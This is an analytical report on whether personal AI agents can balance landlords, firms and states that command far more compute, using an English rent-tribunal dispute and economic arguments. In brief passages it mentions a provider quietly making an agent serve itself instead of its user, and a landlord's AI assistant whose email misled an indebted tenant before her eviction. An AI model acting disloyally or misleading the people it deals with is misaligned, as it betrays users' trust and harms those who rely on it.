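# Personal AI agents against institutions with far more compute

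## What it means to have more AI than someone else

A personal AI agent is an AI system that acts on one person's behalf. It might read the person's messages, fill in forms, compare prices or argue with a company. Firms, states and other institutions also run agents, and can buy or own far more compute, the processing capacity used to train and run AI models. The compute asymmetry is the gap between what an institution can use and what one person's agent has behind it. People disagree over how much this gap matters. Some expect that giving everyone an agent would roughly balance the two sides, while others expect power to go to whoever has the most compute and money. Still others think that law and the limited hours of judges and officials will matter more than either.

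### A rent dispute

England's rent rules are a useful test case because they already give tenants a cheap way to challenge an increase. Since 1 May 2026, a landlord who wants to raise the rent has had to serve notice on a set form, and the tenant can pay £47 to have a tribunal decide the market rent. The tenant has little to lose, as lawyers who advise landlords explain in Mondaq's *Rent Increases Under Fire*, because the tribunal cannot set a rent above the landlord's figure and the old rent continues until the decision. The tribunal works almost entirely from written papers. This suits a language model rather well, since the job is to read a tenancy agreement, find rents for similar flats and write an argument.

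Some tenants have started. Wilkins (2026), in *Tenant Uses AI to Beat Down His Landlord in Court*, retells a London Centric story about David, a south London tenant whose landlord wanted another £17.92 a month. David looked up similar flats on the listings site Zoopla, then had an AI model draft his paperwork and check his reasoning. The tribunal rejected the rise and also cut his existing rent by about $279 a month. Loosemore (2026), in *Why the Government’s flagship rent policy won’t survive contact with AI*, expects agents to take over nearly the whole job. He writes about government and technology, and his own experiments persuaded him that today's agents can already do most of an application once the tenant lets them read the relevant messages. (That is one blogger's trial and one tenant's victory, so it says little about how often agents win.)

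The other side might be a large landlord with about 4,000 flats. *Chatbots are becoming a new reality for renters* (Bisaha, 2026) reports that at Park La Brea, a Los Angeles complex of roughly that size, a chatbot named Liv answers tenants first. Such systems are common in the United States. Bisnow's *AI Is Coming For Delinquent Renters* reports that building managers use one vendor's chatbot to chase late rent in more than a million apartments, and in some cases to draft eviction notices. An English landlord could have a similar system write every rent notice and answer every challenge.

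The landlord would also know the rents that people actually signed for in thousands of comparable flats, which the tenant's agent cannot look up. Tribunals give this kind of evidence a lot of weight. In its first published decision under the new rules, about a flat at Skylark Point in London, the tribunal preferred the landlord's evidence of achieved rents to the tenant's evidence of advertised ones. Legal 500's *Key Takeaways From Our Renters’ Rights Act Roundtable Series* (2026) suggests that this could favour large institutional landlords.

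So each side has an AI system. Are they now equal?

Landlord Knowledge's *Hello Neighbour* covers a review of all 336 published decisions between 1 May and 11 November 2026. Landlords asked for a median rise of 10.0% and got 6.2%. Of the 300 decisions that set a rent, 237 raised it, and 20 put it below what the tenant was already paying. These figures don't settle the question, because they combine big landlords with small ones, and tenants who used AI with tenants who didn't. A more precise answer requires knowing what "having an AI system" consists of, and what it would mean for one side to have more of it.

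### Models, instances and compute

A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a procedure that uses them to turn input into output. Developers find those numbers by training the model, which means running huge amounts of text and other data through it and adjusting the parameters to improve its predictions. Training a leading model costs so much that only a few companies can do it.

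Running the finished model is called inference. Language models read and write in tokens, chunks of text that are each about a word or part of a word, and each one takes compute to process. A common rule of thumb is two arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so a model with 100 billion active parameters needs about 200 billion operations for each token it writes. An agent that reads a whole inbox, or reasons at length before it answers, uses more compute because it processes more tokens.

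The tenant's agent and the landlord's system may well be two instances, or running copies, of the same model. They would then have the same training and general knowledge, but differ in their instructions, the records they can open and how many tokens their owners will pay for.

Frontier models are the most capable models at a given time, and most people use them through a company's servers. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download. Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agentic Inequality* that open weights remove only one obstacle, because users still need the compute and engineering skill to run the model, and better-resourced users have more of both. People who use a hosted model don't have to run it themselves, but the provider controls updates and access.

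With that control, a provider might quietly make an agent serve it instead of the user. From here on, this report assumes that the tenant's agent is entirely loyal. The assumption is generous, but it isolates the effect of the compute gap. If giving each side one loyal agent does not make them equal, disloyal agents will hardly do better, and even if it does, someone still has to secure that loyalty.

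Comparing amounts of compute requires a unit, because chips differ. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, uses the H100-equivalent, the capacity of one Nvidia H100, which was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. The method in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* is to take the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second, divide by the H100's figure, and multiply by the number of chips:

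H100-equivalents = number of chips × (peak operations of the chip ÷ peak operations of an H100)

Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them make 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's cumulative capacity at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI later estimated that Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, shipped 2 million in the third quarter of 2026. An ordinary laptop is a small fraction of one H100-equivalent. A tenant with a hosted chatbot uses a share of a data centre's chips for a few seconds at a time.

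The unit is crude because it rests on paper specifications, and for inference a chip's memory and its links to other chips matter as well as its raw speed. Most of the sales estimates also have uncertainty ranges that span a factor of about two. Errors of that size could erase a gap of 1.5 to one, but not a gap of a thousand to one. It also matters whether a figure counts the compute a company owns or the compute it uses, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* distinguishes because the two can differ.

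### Workers that an institution can copy

Earlier office technology mostly made workers faster. A landlord with better software for its lettings team still needed the team. To handle twice as many disputes, it had to hire and train more people or pay a law firm that had already done so. An AI model is already trained when the landlord starts using it, so a second instance has the same initial knowledge and skills as the first. The landlord pays for the compute each instance uses and stops paying when the disputes end.

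Jorge Barro, an economist at Texas A&M University, told Bisaha that the large landlords he hears from struggle to fill positions and have begun to ask whether a machine could do the work. He also thinks companies will always need people for the cases the AI can't handle.

Tenants and landlords can both start more instances of an AI agent. For a tenant who could never have paid a lawyer, the first instance is probably the biggest improvement. A large landlord has more use for further copies because more money is at stake. Loosemore gives an average rent in England of about £1,500 a month, rising by 4% a year. A tenant who disputes that rise stands to save about £60 a month, or £720 a year. For a landlord with 4,000 such flats, the same rise is worth £2.88 million a year.

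Neither party would have reason to spend £5,000 of compute on a single £720 dispute, but the landlord might reasonably spend that much on one well-organised file of achieved rents that its agents can reuse in all 4,000 cases. The tenant's agent has only the one case, so unless tenants share their work, each of them has to pay for the same research separately.

### Availability, quality and quantity

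Sharp and colleagues, three researchers with Oxford affiliations and one at Google DeepMind, give the fullest framework for comparing the two sides in a paper revised in August 2026. They use the term "agentic inequality" for disparities in power and outcomes that arise from unequal access to agents and from differences in the agents' quality and number. They divide it into three dimensions.

Availability is whether someone can use an agent at all. Formally, the service has to exist, the law has to permit it, and the infrastructure has to be there. In practice, availability also depends on cost, language and digital skill. Two neighbours may both have a free chatbot on their phones, but only the one who reads English comfortably may manage to file an application with it.

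Quality covers the model's underlying intelligence, its speed, its reliability, its behavioural tendencies and the outside tools and data it can use. Sharp and colleagues think intelligence and tool use matter most for inequality. Tool use matters in the rent dispute because, even if both sides have the same model, the landlord's agent can search a database of signed leases while the tenant's agent sees only adverts.

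Quantity is the number of agents someone can run. How many agents a tenant faces depends both on how many the landlord can run and on how many other tenants are in dispute at the same time. Loosemore puts the share of tenants who challenge a rent rise at roughly 0.1%, though he took that estimate from Anthropic's chatbot Claude and it shouldn't be relied on heavily. At that rate, four of the landlord's 4,000 tenants go to the tribunal, and a landlord that can run one agent per flat could put a thousand on each dispute. If every tenant went, the landlord would have only one agent for each. The extra agents may not help much, since near-identical agents tend to duplicate each other's work.

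More compute affects the three dimensions unequally. It increases quantity almost directly, and within quality it allows greater speed and longer reasoning, but it does not give a tenant the landlord's records. A tenant with a hundred times more compute would still be looking at adverts, so some of what looks like a compute advantage in this dispute is really an advantage in data.

Sharp and colleagues argue that two features distinguish unequal access to AI agents from older technological divides. The first is scalable delegation, which makes a person who runs many agents more like a manager with a workforce than someone with a better tool. The second is direct competition between agents, which may bid, plan and negotiate against each other at machine speed and so settle contests that people used to settle. In the rent case, a human panel still comes between the two systems, but it would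 not if the agents negotiated next year's rent before the landlord served notice.

Large landlords have always been able to direct a workforce, and rich people have always had better lawyers. Sharp and colleagues ask whether societies that tolerate those gaps should judge agents more strictly. The price of an extra worker and the speed at which one can be added seem to be new. Sharp and colleagues also concede that researchers have barely measured automated negotiation or large-scale delegation, so their framework can help identify a gap but not measure its size.

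### Better off, level, or able to resist

Discussions of personal agents often run together three questions that can have different answers.

Agents plausibly make many people better off by increasing their absolute capability, meaning what they can do regardless of what others can do. Brian Pace, a tenant Bisaha met at Park La Brea, sent the chatbot a photograph of a flooded hallway and saw a maintenance crew within an hour. He benefited even though the agent belonged to his landlord. Sharp and colleagues discuss a standard of justice that fits this focus on absolute capability, under which everyone should have an agent good enough to be useful, even if others have stronger agents or more of them.

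Whether individuals keep up with institutions depends on positional capability, which means what an agent can do compared with its opponent. Brian Pace found it harder than before to reach a human about a leaking ceiling, and told Bisaha that he had become easier to ignore. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* points to early evidence that when agents negotiate, the weaker one predictably loses.

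That 2026 paper does not settle whether such losses are worse than existing inequalities. It also suggests that agents could greatly reduce the power of online platforms over their users.

In the rent dispute, a tenant could gain in absolute terms and still lose ground to the landlord. Thirty-one of the 336 challenges that Landlord Knowledge describes ended before the tribunal considered the rent, mostly because landlords had made mistakes such as giving too little notice or using the wrong form. An article on Mondaq advises landlords to automate the checks for such mistakes. If a landlord's system never got a date wrong, tenants would lose the wins they now get from landlords' carelessness, however good their own agents became.

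A tenant needs less compute to resist a landlord than to keep up with one. Resisting requires a move that the landlord cannot override and that costs the landlord money. Under the English rules, the tenant can challenge a rent increase at a tribunal for £47. Mondaq advises landlords to budget for one to three months of lost increase per challenge, even if they win in full. On the average figures above, that is £60 to £180. But this leverage comes from the statute. If Parliament let tribunals backdate increases, the tenant's agent would immediately lose it, even with the same compute.

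Sukheja's *Woman evicted from North Carolina home* describes a tenant, Laura Mack, who owed nearly $4,000 in rent and asked for time until 30 November. She received an email agreeing to this from what turned out to be the landlord's AI assistant. She was evicted anyway, and the landlord's spokesman pointed to a court ruling from October. A loyal agent might have warned her that the email gave her little protection against that ruling, but it is hard to see how even a thousand agents would have kept her in her home.

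## The case that an agent for every person balances institutions

OpenAI's founders argued for giving everyone an AI when they launched the non-profit laboratory in December 2015, long before an AI could fill in a tribunal form. Elon Musk told the journalist Steven Levy that "the best defense against the misuse of AI" was to "empower as many people as possible to have AI". *Elon Musk and the founding of OpenAI* (Greenspun, 2023) quotes this from Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk. *Should AI Be Open?* (Alexander, 2015) reproduces more of the interview, including Sam Altman's hope that everyone would have AI freely, "not a single entity that is a million times more powerful than any human".

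The founders were especially worried about Google. *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI* (Isaacson, 2023) describes a dinner at which they discussed whether a few corporate systems or many independent ones would be safer. They decided that many independent systems would be safer because they would check one another.

Levy asked whether this would also empower Dr. Evil. Altman replied that humanity already restrains its villains because most people are good and can act together, and he expected many AIs to restrain a few bad ones in the same way. But people can restrain a villain partly because each villain is only one person. Someone running a million instances would have more agents than a hundred thousand people with one each.

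Altman promised that OpenAI would share its work as open source. Alexander, a blogger, objected mainly that the most careless developer could take that work and build a dangerous AI first. He also thought it odd to worry about AI making the rich richer, since software costs almost nothing to copy. But running the copies still takes compute, so free code does not let a tenant run as many agents as a large landlord can.

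OpenAI's launch statement was a little more cautious than its founders were. MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted it as calling for AI "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". The copy now on OpenAI's website (OpenAI, 2015) lacks the word "safely". However, the company has since restricted access to its most capable models, citing safety and competition.

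### Zuckerberg's balance of power

Mark Zuckerberg made a much fuller version of this case in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, dated 10 August 2026. He expects people to be using superintelligence, meaning AI beyond human capacity, within a few years.

Zuckerberg argues that because people's values conflict, a single superintelligence would have to put some people's values above others', even if its makers meant well. He doesn't think better technology can remove that problem. Societies already deal with conflicting values by letting people and institutions with competing interests check each other. He argues that if a few people, firms or governments held superintelligence, or if an AI held that power itself, everyone else would do worse. He concludes that companies should distribute superintelligence to everyone, as agents that pursue each person's goals and not the company's.

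The argument against a single superintelligence seems strong, but it would also support a hundred competing superintelligences all owned by large firms. To argue that individuals should have their own, Zuckerberg has to say what changes when everyone has one, and he does this with three thought experiments.

- If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win in court even when wrong on the merits. If everyone had one, justice would be fairer than it is today, when one side often has more skill and money.
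- One person with a cybersecurity superintelligence could break into almost any system. If everyone had one, people would use it to find and fix the weaknesses, and all systems would become more secure.
- A single business with superintelligence would outcompete all the others. If everyone had it, more people could create new things, and the economy would be more dynamic.

Each example compares one person or firm having superintelligence with everyone having it. None covers the case in which everyone has it but some can run far more of it. Meta's own plans create that case, since everyone would get a free version and people who want more compute would bid for it in an auction.

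A good reply, at least for the first two examples, is that extra compute may stop helping past some point. A superintelligent lawyer might find the best available argument in a rent dispute within a minute, and a landlord who runs ten thousand more copies would only find the same argument. Software security might have a similar limit. Zuckerberg expects superintelligence to make most code verifiably secure, and if that happens, an attacker with more compute would have fewer vulnerabilities left to find. It's harder to see a limit in business, where a product that is slightly better or a month earlier can take most of the customers.

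### Who gets the compute

Zuckerberg also considers how to divide a finite supply of compute. He thinks that once AI systems can improve themselves, any lab that does not spend substantial compute on self-improvement will fall behind. He recognizes that this threatens the balance he describes, because a self-improving system might get 100 times as much intelligence from each gigawatt. It could then have more effective compute than everyone else combined while using a fraction of the world's supply.

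That fraction is very small. Suppose the system uses a share *f* of the world's compute and is *g* times as efficient as everything else. It draws level with everyone else combined when

*f* × *g* = 1 − *f*, or *f* = 1 ÷ (1 + *g*).

With *g* = 100, *f* comes to just under 1%.

Zuckerberg proposes that Meta, other labs and cloud companies build enough compute to stay competitive in self-improvement while committing the "significant majority" of it to people's own goals. By his own figure, even 99% would not be enough if the efficiency gains stayed inside the self-improving system. The plan therefore works only if the gains reach people's agents quickly or several labs make them at about the same time. He mentions the second possibility and says that AI companies copy each other's innovations within months. But he also calls a two-month lead "incredibly valuable", which suggests that a lot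 could happen before the others catch up.

Giving people in general most of the compute also wouldn't give any one of them as much as the lab. Zuckerberg gives no exact split, but if users had 80% and three billion of them shared it equally, a lab with the other 20% would have 750 million times as much compute as each user. The users' larger total would help them against the lab only if they could use it together.

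### Bargaining without lawyers

In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Seb Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but writes here in a personal capacity, describes how personal agents might balance institutions. He builds on the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that a polluter and a neighbour could settle their conflict by private deal if transaction costs were low. These are the costs of finding the other people affected, agreeing on terms and enforcing them, and they are usually high. Krier expects personal agents to reduce them so far that individuals could settle many disputes directly. A legal job that costs $10,000 today might cost pennies in compute.

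His most relevant example is a factory that has 10,000 residents nearby and wants to increase its emissions. Few of them would organise today, but with agents, he writes, they could form a coalition almost instantly and name a collective price.

Suppose the factory's emissions cost each of 10,000 residents $200, or $2 million in total, and are worth $1.5 million to the factory. If organising costs each resident $300, nobody bothers, and the factory goes ahead even though it does more harm than good. If agents cut that cost to $1, the residents can stop it. If they have a right to clean air, they refuse the factory's best offer of $1.5 million. If the factory has a right to pollute, they have to pay it at least $1.5 million to stop, or $150 each. The air is clean in both cases, but in the second the residents are at least $1.5 million poorer. Krier accepts this and says that the choice of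 starting rights is a constitutional matter that agents cannot settle.

Even when organising is easy, each resident has a reason to let the others pay, because those who stay out of the deal breathe the same air as those who paid. Krier proposes rules against people who hold out for an absurd price when a developer wants to buy their consent, such as a charge that rises with the price they claim. Some authority would also have to enforce any rules for people who refuse to contribute.

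The rent dispute fits his argument fairly well. The large landlord's main advantage was its record of the rents that tenants had actually signed for. Each tenant knows their own rent, so if the agents of a few hundred tenants shared those figures, they could build much of the same evidence with very little compute.

Krier's main premise is that agents will dramatically reduce transaction costs. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2026) expect the same in *The Coasean singularity?*, and Obadia (2026) starts from this expectation in a programme thesis for ARIA, a British research agency. Lower transaction costs also help landlords and factories, but they probably help scattered individuals more, because companies have already paid to organise themselves.

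Krier says less about the compute gap itself. He points out that a billionaire's phone is no more powerful than anyone else's, and expects the same to be true of agents as they get cheaper. But a billionaire could use ten thousand agents at once because they can work without his attention, whereas he has little use for a second phone. Krier suggests that governments or charities provide a basic agent to people who can't afford one, much as public defenders provide legal help, or give everyone some compute credits.

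### Agents that work for users

Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, are less confident that the market will produce such agents. They expect the first successful agents to be "platform agents", which companies like Google, Amazon and Meta control and design to serve their own interests. They want "agent advocates" instead, which a user controls and which act only for that user.

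The argument is that personal agents would shift power to users by making them less dependent on platforms. Platforms keep users partly because leaving is a nuisance and partly because everyone else is there. A personal agent could gather a person's feeds from several social networks in one place, or run a group chat across different messaging services, so the person could leave one company without losing contact with friends. It could also do the tedious work of coordinating with other users. Buyers and sellers would each have their own agent and would depend less on a platform that profits as the middleman.

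Loyalty alone doesn't get them there. Kapoor and colleagues ask for three things:

- broad public access to compute and to capable models that platforms don't own
- open standards, so that agents from different makers can work together safely
- market regulation that stops platforms from shutting advocates out

They ask for public compute because they doubt that good advocates will run on people's own devices soon. If so, affordable compute matters as much as open models do. They also want democracies to fund public AI models, because the companies that release open models today could stop, or could forbid uses that take revenue from their platforms.

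One suggestion in their paper that bears directly on the compute gap is that a user could tell an agent to deal only with agents of the same capability level, which might reduce the risk of an arms race. This would work for someone buying a second-hand bicycle, who can go to another seller, but a tenant with a rent notice has only one landlord and can't refuse to deal with that landlord's agent on the grounds that it is more capable.

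Zuckerberg also promises loyal agents, but they would come from one of the companies that Kapoor and colleagues don't want as intermediaries. Mike Masnick raises a similar concern in Techdirt's *Zuckerberg Is Right About Open, Decentralized AI* (2026). He has argued for decentralisation for years and agrees with much of what Zuckerberg's essay says about it, but he doesn't trust Zuckerberg to deliver it, because Facebook did so much to centralise the social web.

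### What the view needs

Even with perfectly loyal agents, the view rests on four premises about the world.

1. **Returns to compute diminish.** A thousandfold advantage is about ten doublings. If each doubling added one percentage point to a landlord's chance of winning, the whole advantage would be worth ten points, which a tenant with a strong case could often survive.
2. **Institutions compete with each other.** Zuckerberg wants several leading labs whose models have different values, and Krier relies on rival providers to drive out bad agents. A tenant benefits in the same way if another landlord would charge less. If all the landlords in a city acted as one, the tenant would face their combined resources.
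3. **A good agent is enough for most purposes.** Most of what people want from an agent, such as a correct form or a cheaper tariff, involves no opponent who is trying to outspend them.
4. **Defenders gain from wide access.** Zuckerberg argues that open-source software has proved more secure because more people can find its flaws, and that companies have recently used open models to repair weaknesses after security incidents.

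The view doesn't need all four to hold in every case. If a good agent can already write the best possible rent application, it hardly matters how quickly returns diminish after that. Where there is no such limit, as in Zuckerberg's business example, the view depends mostly on diminishing returns, and they may not be enough if a small lead decides who wins.

### More compute for the defenders

Zuckerberg does not want compute to be equal in every contest. He thinks defenders must always have more power and resources than the people they guard against. Discussing cyberattacks and bioterrorism, he writes that the police and the military already have more weapons and intelligence than private citizens. He says that with AI they will also have more compute, which will give them "significantly more intelligence from the same models", and that they will sometimes have better models too.

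This can fit his argument for balance if balance doesn't mean equality. The state would need more compute than any single attacker, but less than the public as a whole:

strongest attacker < state < all citizens together

The police could then stop a criminal, while citizens could still check the police. Democracies are already supposed to work roughly this way. But it depends on citizens being able to combine their resources, which Krier's coalitions would have to make possible.

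The passage fits badly with the lawyer example, though. If more compute gets significantly more intelligence out of the same model when the police use it against a hacker, it should presumably do so when a landlord uses it against a tenant. Hacking may reward extra intelligence more than litigation does, but Zuckerberg doesn't argue for this, and his claim that equal access to a lawyer would produce a fair trial depends on it.

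It is also not always clear who the defender is. A tax authority with a lot of compute is defending the public when it looks for fraud. But when it sends an honest taxpayer the wrong bill, the taxpayer is the defender, and their agent has to argue against an authority that can use the same compute.

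## The case that AI power follows compute and money

The tax authority would have its own agents, as would most organisations that people might want an agent to deal with. *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement* (Kulveit, 2025) bases an objection on this. Gradual disempowerment is the idea that people could slowly lose influence over the world as institutions come to rely on AI instead of people. Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, thinks that giving everyone an AI representative loyal to them would help, but that people would probably lose influence anyway.

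### Institutions get agents too

He begins with a made-up division of agency, roughly the ability to pursue goals and get results. Individuals have 60%, corporations 20% and states 20%. He then supposes that every individual gets an AI, and asks whether corporations and states get them too.

Kulveit finds it strange to expect that you would have an AI devoted to you while the AI labs and the US government had none, and anyone who expects this has to explain why. If these institutions do have such AIs, theirs will probably be far more powerful than yours, because an owner who spends more on compute gets more out of an AI. Every citizen might still have some guaranteed minimum.

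Suppose AI tripled what each individual could do but multiplied what corporations and states could do by ten. Individuals' share would fall from 60% to 31% (180 out of 580). If the multipliers were swapped, their share would rise to 83%. That could happen, because a tenant who never had a lawyer may gain more from an agent than a landlord who already had several. So the objection depends on institutions gaining more than individuals, and Kulveit offers two reasons to think they would.

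### Past the limit of the human brain

Large companies already have better lawyers than most people who sue them, and Kulveit bets that AI will widen their advantage. Today both sides rely on human brains. A company can hire the best lawyer in the country, but on some questions it can do no better than its cleverest employee, so an individual can sometimes outwit it. With AI, the company can pay for a stronger model or let the model reason for longer. Kulveit imagines a cheap, small model arguing for the individual against a much newer corporate model with as much inference compute as it can use, and he expects the individual's model to lose.

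Companies also use human brains rather inefficiently. They have to spread their thinking across many people, who lose information as they pass it on and delay each other's decisions. A person's brain is already good at running that person, so moving to AI removes more obstacles for the company than for the person. Kulveit would bet that "it is easier to upload Google, than to upload you".

Companies still rely on people for some of the work. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* describes a scenario from Anthropic in which firms of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000, but it also reports that human code review has become the new bottleneck at Anthropic. As long as people have to check the work, the size of a company's staff still partly limits its output.

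It is less certain that having a stronger model means the company wins. As with Zuckerberg's superintelligent lawyers, the cheap model may already find the best argument there is. Kulveit admits that the outcome is unclear and says he would like a theory of how differences in cognitive power affect the deals people can reach. His research group tried to study this by having AIs bargain with each other, but cut the work back to almost nothing for lack of funding.

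### Many copies with one goal

Kulveit's other reason is that the company can design its agents to share information and follow one strategy, while a million personal agents would have a million people's goals and might struggle to agree on anything. This would apply even if the company could use only the same model as everyone else, but run more copies of it.

This is a problem for Krier's coalition of residents near a factory. In the earlier version, the residents all wanted the same thing. In a real town, some residents would work at the factory, and a loyal agent for one of them might have to argue against the coalition. Agents that represent people more faithfully also bring more of those people's disagreements into the negotiation, and making negotiation easier can't remove them.

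Companies don't get coordination for free either. Laura Mack's landlord had an AI assistant that agreed to let her pay later, and she lost her home anyway. Two systems with different records and instructions can contradict each other even if one company owns both. But the company can connect its systems, whereas no engineer can give a million people the same goals. (It was also the tenant who paid for the landlord's muddle.)

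People can still work together for one purpose while disagreeing about everything else. Four thousand tenants of the same landlord all want lower rents, and their agents could share evidence even if the tenants vote differently. The coordination argument seems much stronger for questions that divide the public, such as how to tax a company or where to build a factory.

Kulveit concludes that people need something like a state aligned with empowering its citizens, and institutions designed to protect individual agency. He still wants personal agents because he thinks it would be worse if only corporations and states had AI representatives.

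The English rent tribunal is a small example of what he has in mind, because it lets a tenant take a step that the landlord can't block. But in his own division of agency, the state is also one of the institutions that gain from AI, and he doesn't explain what would keep it on its citizens' side.

### Who controls the chips

Zuckerberg proposes giving everyone an AI agent. In *Zuckerberg’s AI Manifesto Lost it at Compute*, Goodman (2026) objects that this leaves control with whoever owns the compute, and a few companies own most of it. Even if those companies committed most of their compute to people's own goals, as Zuckerberg wants, they would still decide who gets how much. She thinks he worries about tyranny by governments but treats concentrated private power as unimportant.

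Goodman also cites a 2024 report by the NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, that identified access to compute as a significant chokepoint for people trying to innovate with open-weight models.

She worries that someone else will control your compute, whereas Kulveit worries that your opponent will have more of it. Even a perfectly loyal agent can stop working when the provider raises its prices or closes the account. Under Meta's plan to auction extra compute, a tenant and a landlord might bid in the same auction, and the landlord would have far more at stake.

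Owning infrastructure doesn't always give the owner power over its users. An electricity company can't decide what people write on their laptops, and providers of compute have to compete for customers. But electricity companies usually have legal duties to serve people on fair terms, and Goodman wants something similar for compute. She cites *Technologies of Freedom*, in which Ithiel de Sola Pool argued in the 1980s that new technology could distribute intelligence and freedom widely. Pool understood that this might require rules on access to the underlying infrastructure.

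### Computers shrank, but AI is growing

The personal computer is probably the most encouraging precedent for giving everyone access to powerful technology. In the 1960s computers were huge machines from companies such as IBM, and many people on the left saw them as part of the military-industrial complex. Hobbyists in California wanted small, cheap machines that would give individuals more freedom, and their movement led to the Apple II.

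Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, retells this history in the Windows on Theory post *All Watched Over* and points out that AI is moving in the opposite direction. Scaling laws, the observed pattern that models improve as developers add compute and data, give developers a reason to keep building larger systems in larger data centres. This also weakens Krier's hope that people's agents will become as equal as their phones.

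Barak thinks concentrated power could be the "default path" but isn't inevitable. He accepts that more computation will produce more intelligence, but he thinks people and legislators can still decide to give up some efficiency for individual autonomy.

The history is also a little more reassuring than a comparison of sizes suggests. An Apple II was far less powerful than a mainframe, but its owner could write a letter on it without having to compete with one. Bigger data centres are a problem for the owner of a modest agent mainly when the agent has to compete with them.

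### When money can buy talent

Compute costs money, so the objection also depends on who will have the money. In *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, Laine (2024) argues that AI able to replace human labour would make existing wealth much more powerful. AGI (artificial general intelligence) usually means AI that can do most of the work people can. By "capital" he means money and the productive things it pays for, such as factories, software and data centres.

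Exceptional people are hard to hire today, even with a lot of money, because they are rare, hard to recognise, and often more interested in their own projects than in a higher salary. Laine's examples include the Wright brothers, who used the resources of a bicycle shop to build an aeroplane before Samuel Langley's well-funded project could. He also cites SpaceX's success against Jeff Bezos's Blue Origin, although one reader replied that SpaceX never had less money than Blue Origin. An AI that did research would be easier to hire than a human researcher, because anyone who could pay for the chips could run a copy.

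Copying also helps the tenant, who could never hire the best human lawyer but might use the best AI lawyer for an hour. The difference in the quality of legal help may therefore shrink even as the difference in its quantity grows.

Another reader of Laine's essay objected that companies with far more capital don't reliably beat newcomers. Google invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, but in that reader's view still fell behind OpenAI and Anthropic. Laine's argument suggests a reply: the newcomers had people whom Google couldn't simply buy or copy. But that reply works only if AI can replace the people who decide what to build, as well as those who build it.

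Laine is more concerned with why institutions care about people at all than with inequality between people. A modern state benefits from educated workers, and it has to listen when an important industry goes on strike. If AI did the work and ran the military, those reasons would disappear. Kulveit's citizen-aligned state would therefore have to stay aligned after it no longer needed its citizens' work. Laine thinks democracy is the best protection, but by his figures only about 13% of the world's population lives in a liberal democracy.

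### Income that follows capital

Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, give the economic argument in more detail. Until now, inequality from accumulating capital has tended to correct itself because capital and labour have needed each other. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, so as the rich accumulate capital, each extra piece earns less and workers become more valuable.

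The strength of this correction depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily firms replace workers with machines when wages rise. If wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of equipment and firms respond by using 20% more equipment per worker, σ is about 2. In the standard model with a constant σ,

capital income ÷ labour income = *c* × (*K* ÷ *L*)^((σ − 1) ÷ σ)

where *K* is the amount of capital, *L* is the amount of labour, and *c* is fixed for a given technology. Start with capital earning a third of all income, then double the capital per worker. If σ is 0.5, capital's share falls to 20%. If σ is 2, it rises to about 41%.

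Most estimates put σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor, below 1. Trammell and Patel expect it to rise above 1 once robots and computers can do the work that now holds production back. They think capital's share of income would then approach 100%, which means nearly all income would go to the owners of capital. They report that in 2023 the wealthiest 1% of American households held 54% of household-owned public shares, and the bottom half held 1%.

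Even if everyone had an AI investment adviser, the gap between richer and poorer investors might not close. Trammell and Patel expect people to get the best advice their budget can buy. Suppose $1,000 of AI research raises the return on an investment by one percentage point. Someone with $20,000 invested would gain $200 a year, too little to justify buying the research. Someone with $20 million invested would gain $200,000 a year and could spend part of that on more research.

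In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht finds it plausible that capital's share of income would rise, but thinks it would reach 100% only under extreme conditions. Either machines would have to be perfect substitutes for people, or investment would have to stay profitable however much capital already existed. Fast progress makes the second condition harder to meet because it also makes equipment obsolete. If machines lose 30% of their value each year and savers want a 3% return, every new machine has to earn more than 33% a year indefinitely. Otherwise accumulation stops, perhaps when capital earns 70% or 80% of income.

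Trammell and Patel's remedy is a steep, progressive tax on capital, coordinated across countries so that owners can't escape it. Albrecht replies that people would save less if the tax cut their returns, which would leave workers with less equipment and lower their wages.

Albrecht's criticism of the 100% endpoint seems right, but the argument about power doesn't need that endpoint. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) makes the weaker claim that capital's share may rise greatly even if many well-paid jobs remain. Suppose total income triples while labour's share falls from two-thirds to 30%. Workers as a group would earn 35% more than before, and the owners of capital would receive 6.3 times as much. Both groups could buy more compute than before, but the owners could increase their purchases by much more.

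A lead in compute is expensive to keep because chips become obsolete. If they lose 30% of their value each year, $1 billion of chips is worth $343 million after three years. A company that stopped buying chips could lose its lead fairly quickly, although few individuals could take over that lead.

### Forty-eight hours against 200 million

Suppose an agent costs $5 an hour. Someone who spends $20 a month on AI gets 48 hours a year. A company that spends $1 billion gets 200 million hours, enough to run about 22,800 agents day and night for a year.

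Five dollars is an assumption, but a plausible one. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* estimated in 2025 that it would cost $1 to $10 for GPT-5 to do a debugging task that takes a software engineer an hour. Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, used data from METR, which measures how long a task AI agents can complete. At their most economical, the agents he examined cost between $0.40 and $40 an hour, and one cost $350 an hour on the longest tasks it could manage.

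| Price per agent-hour | $240 buys | $1 billion buys |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $0.40 | 600 hours | 2.5 billion hours |
| $5 | 48 hours | 200 million hours |
| $40 | 6 hours | 25 million hours |
| $350 | 41 minutes | 2.9 million hours |

The company gets about 4.2 million times as many hours in every row. Cheaper AI lets the individual do much more, but the ratio stays the same unless the budgets change.

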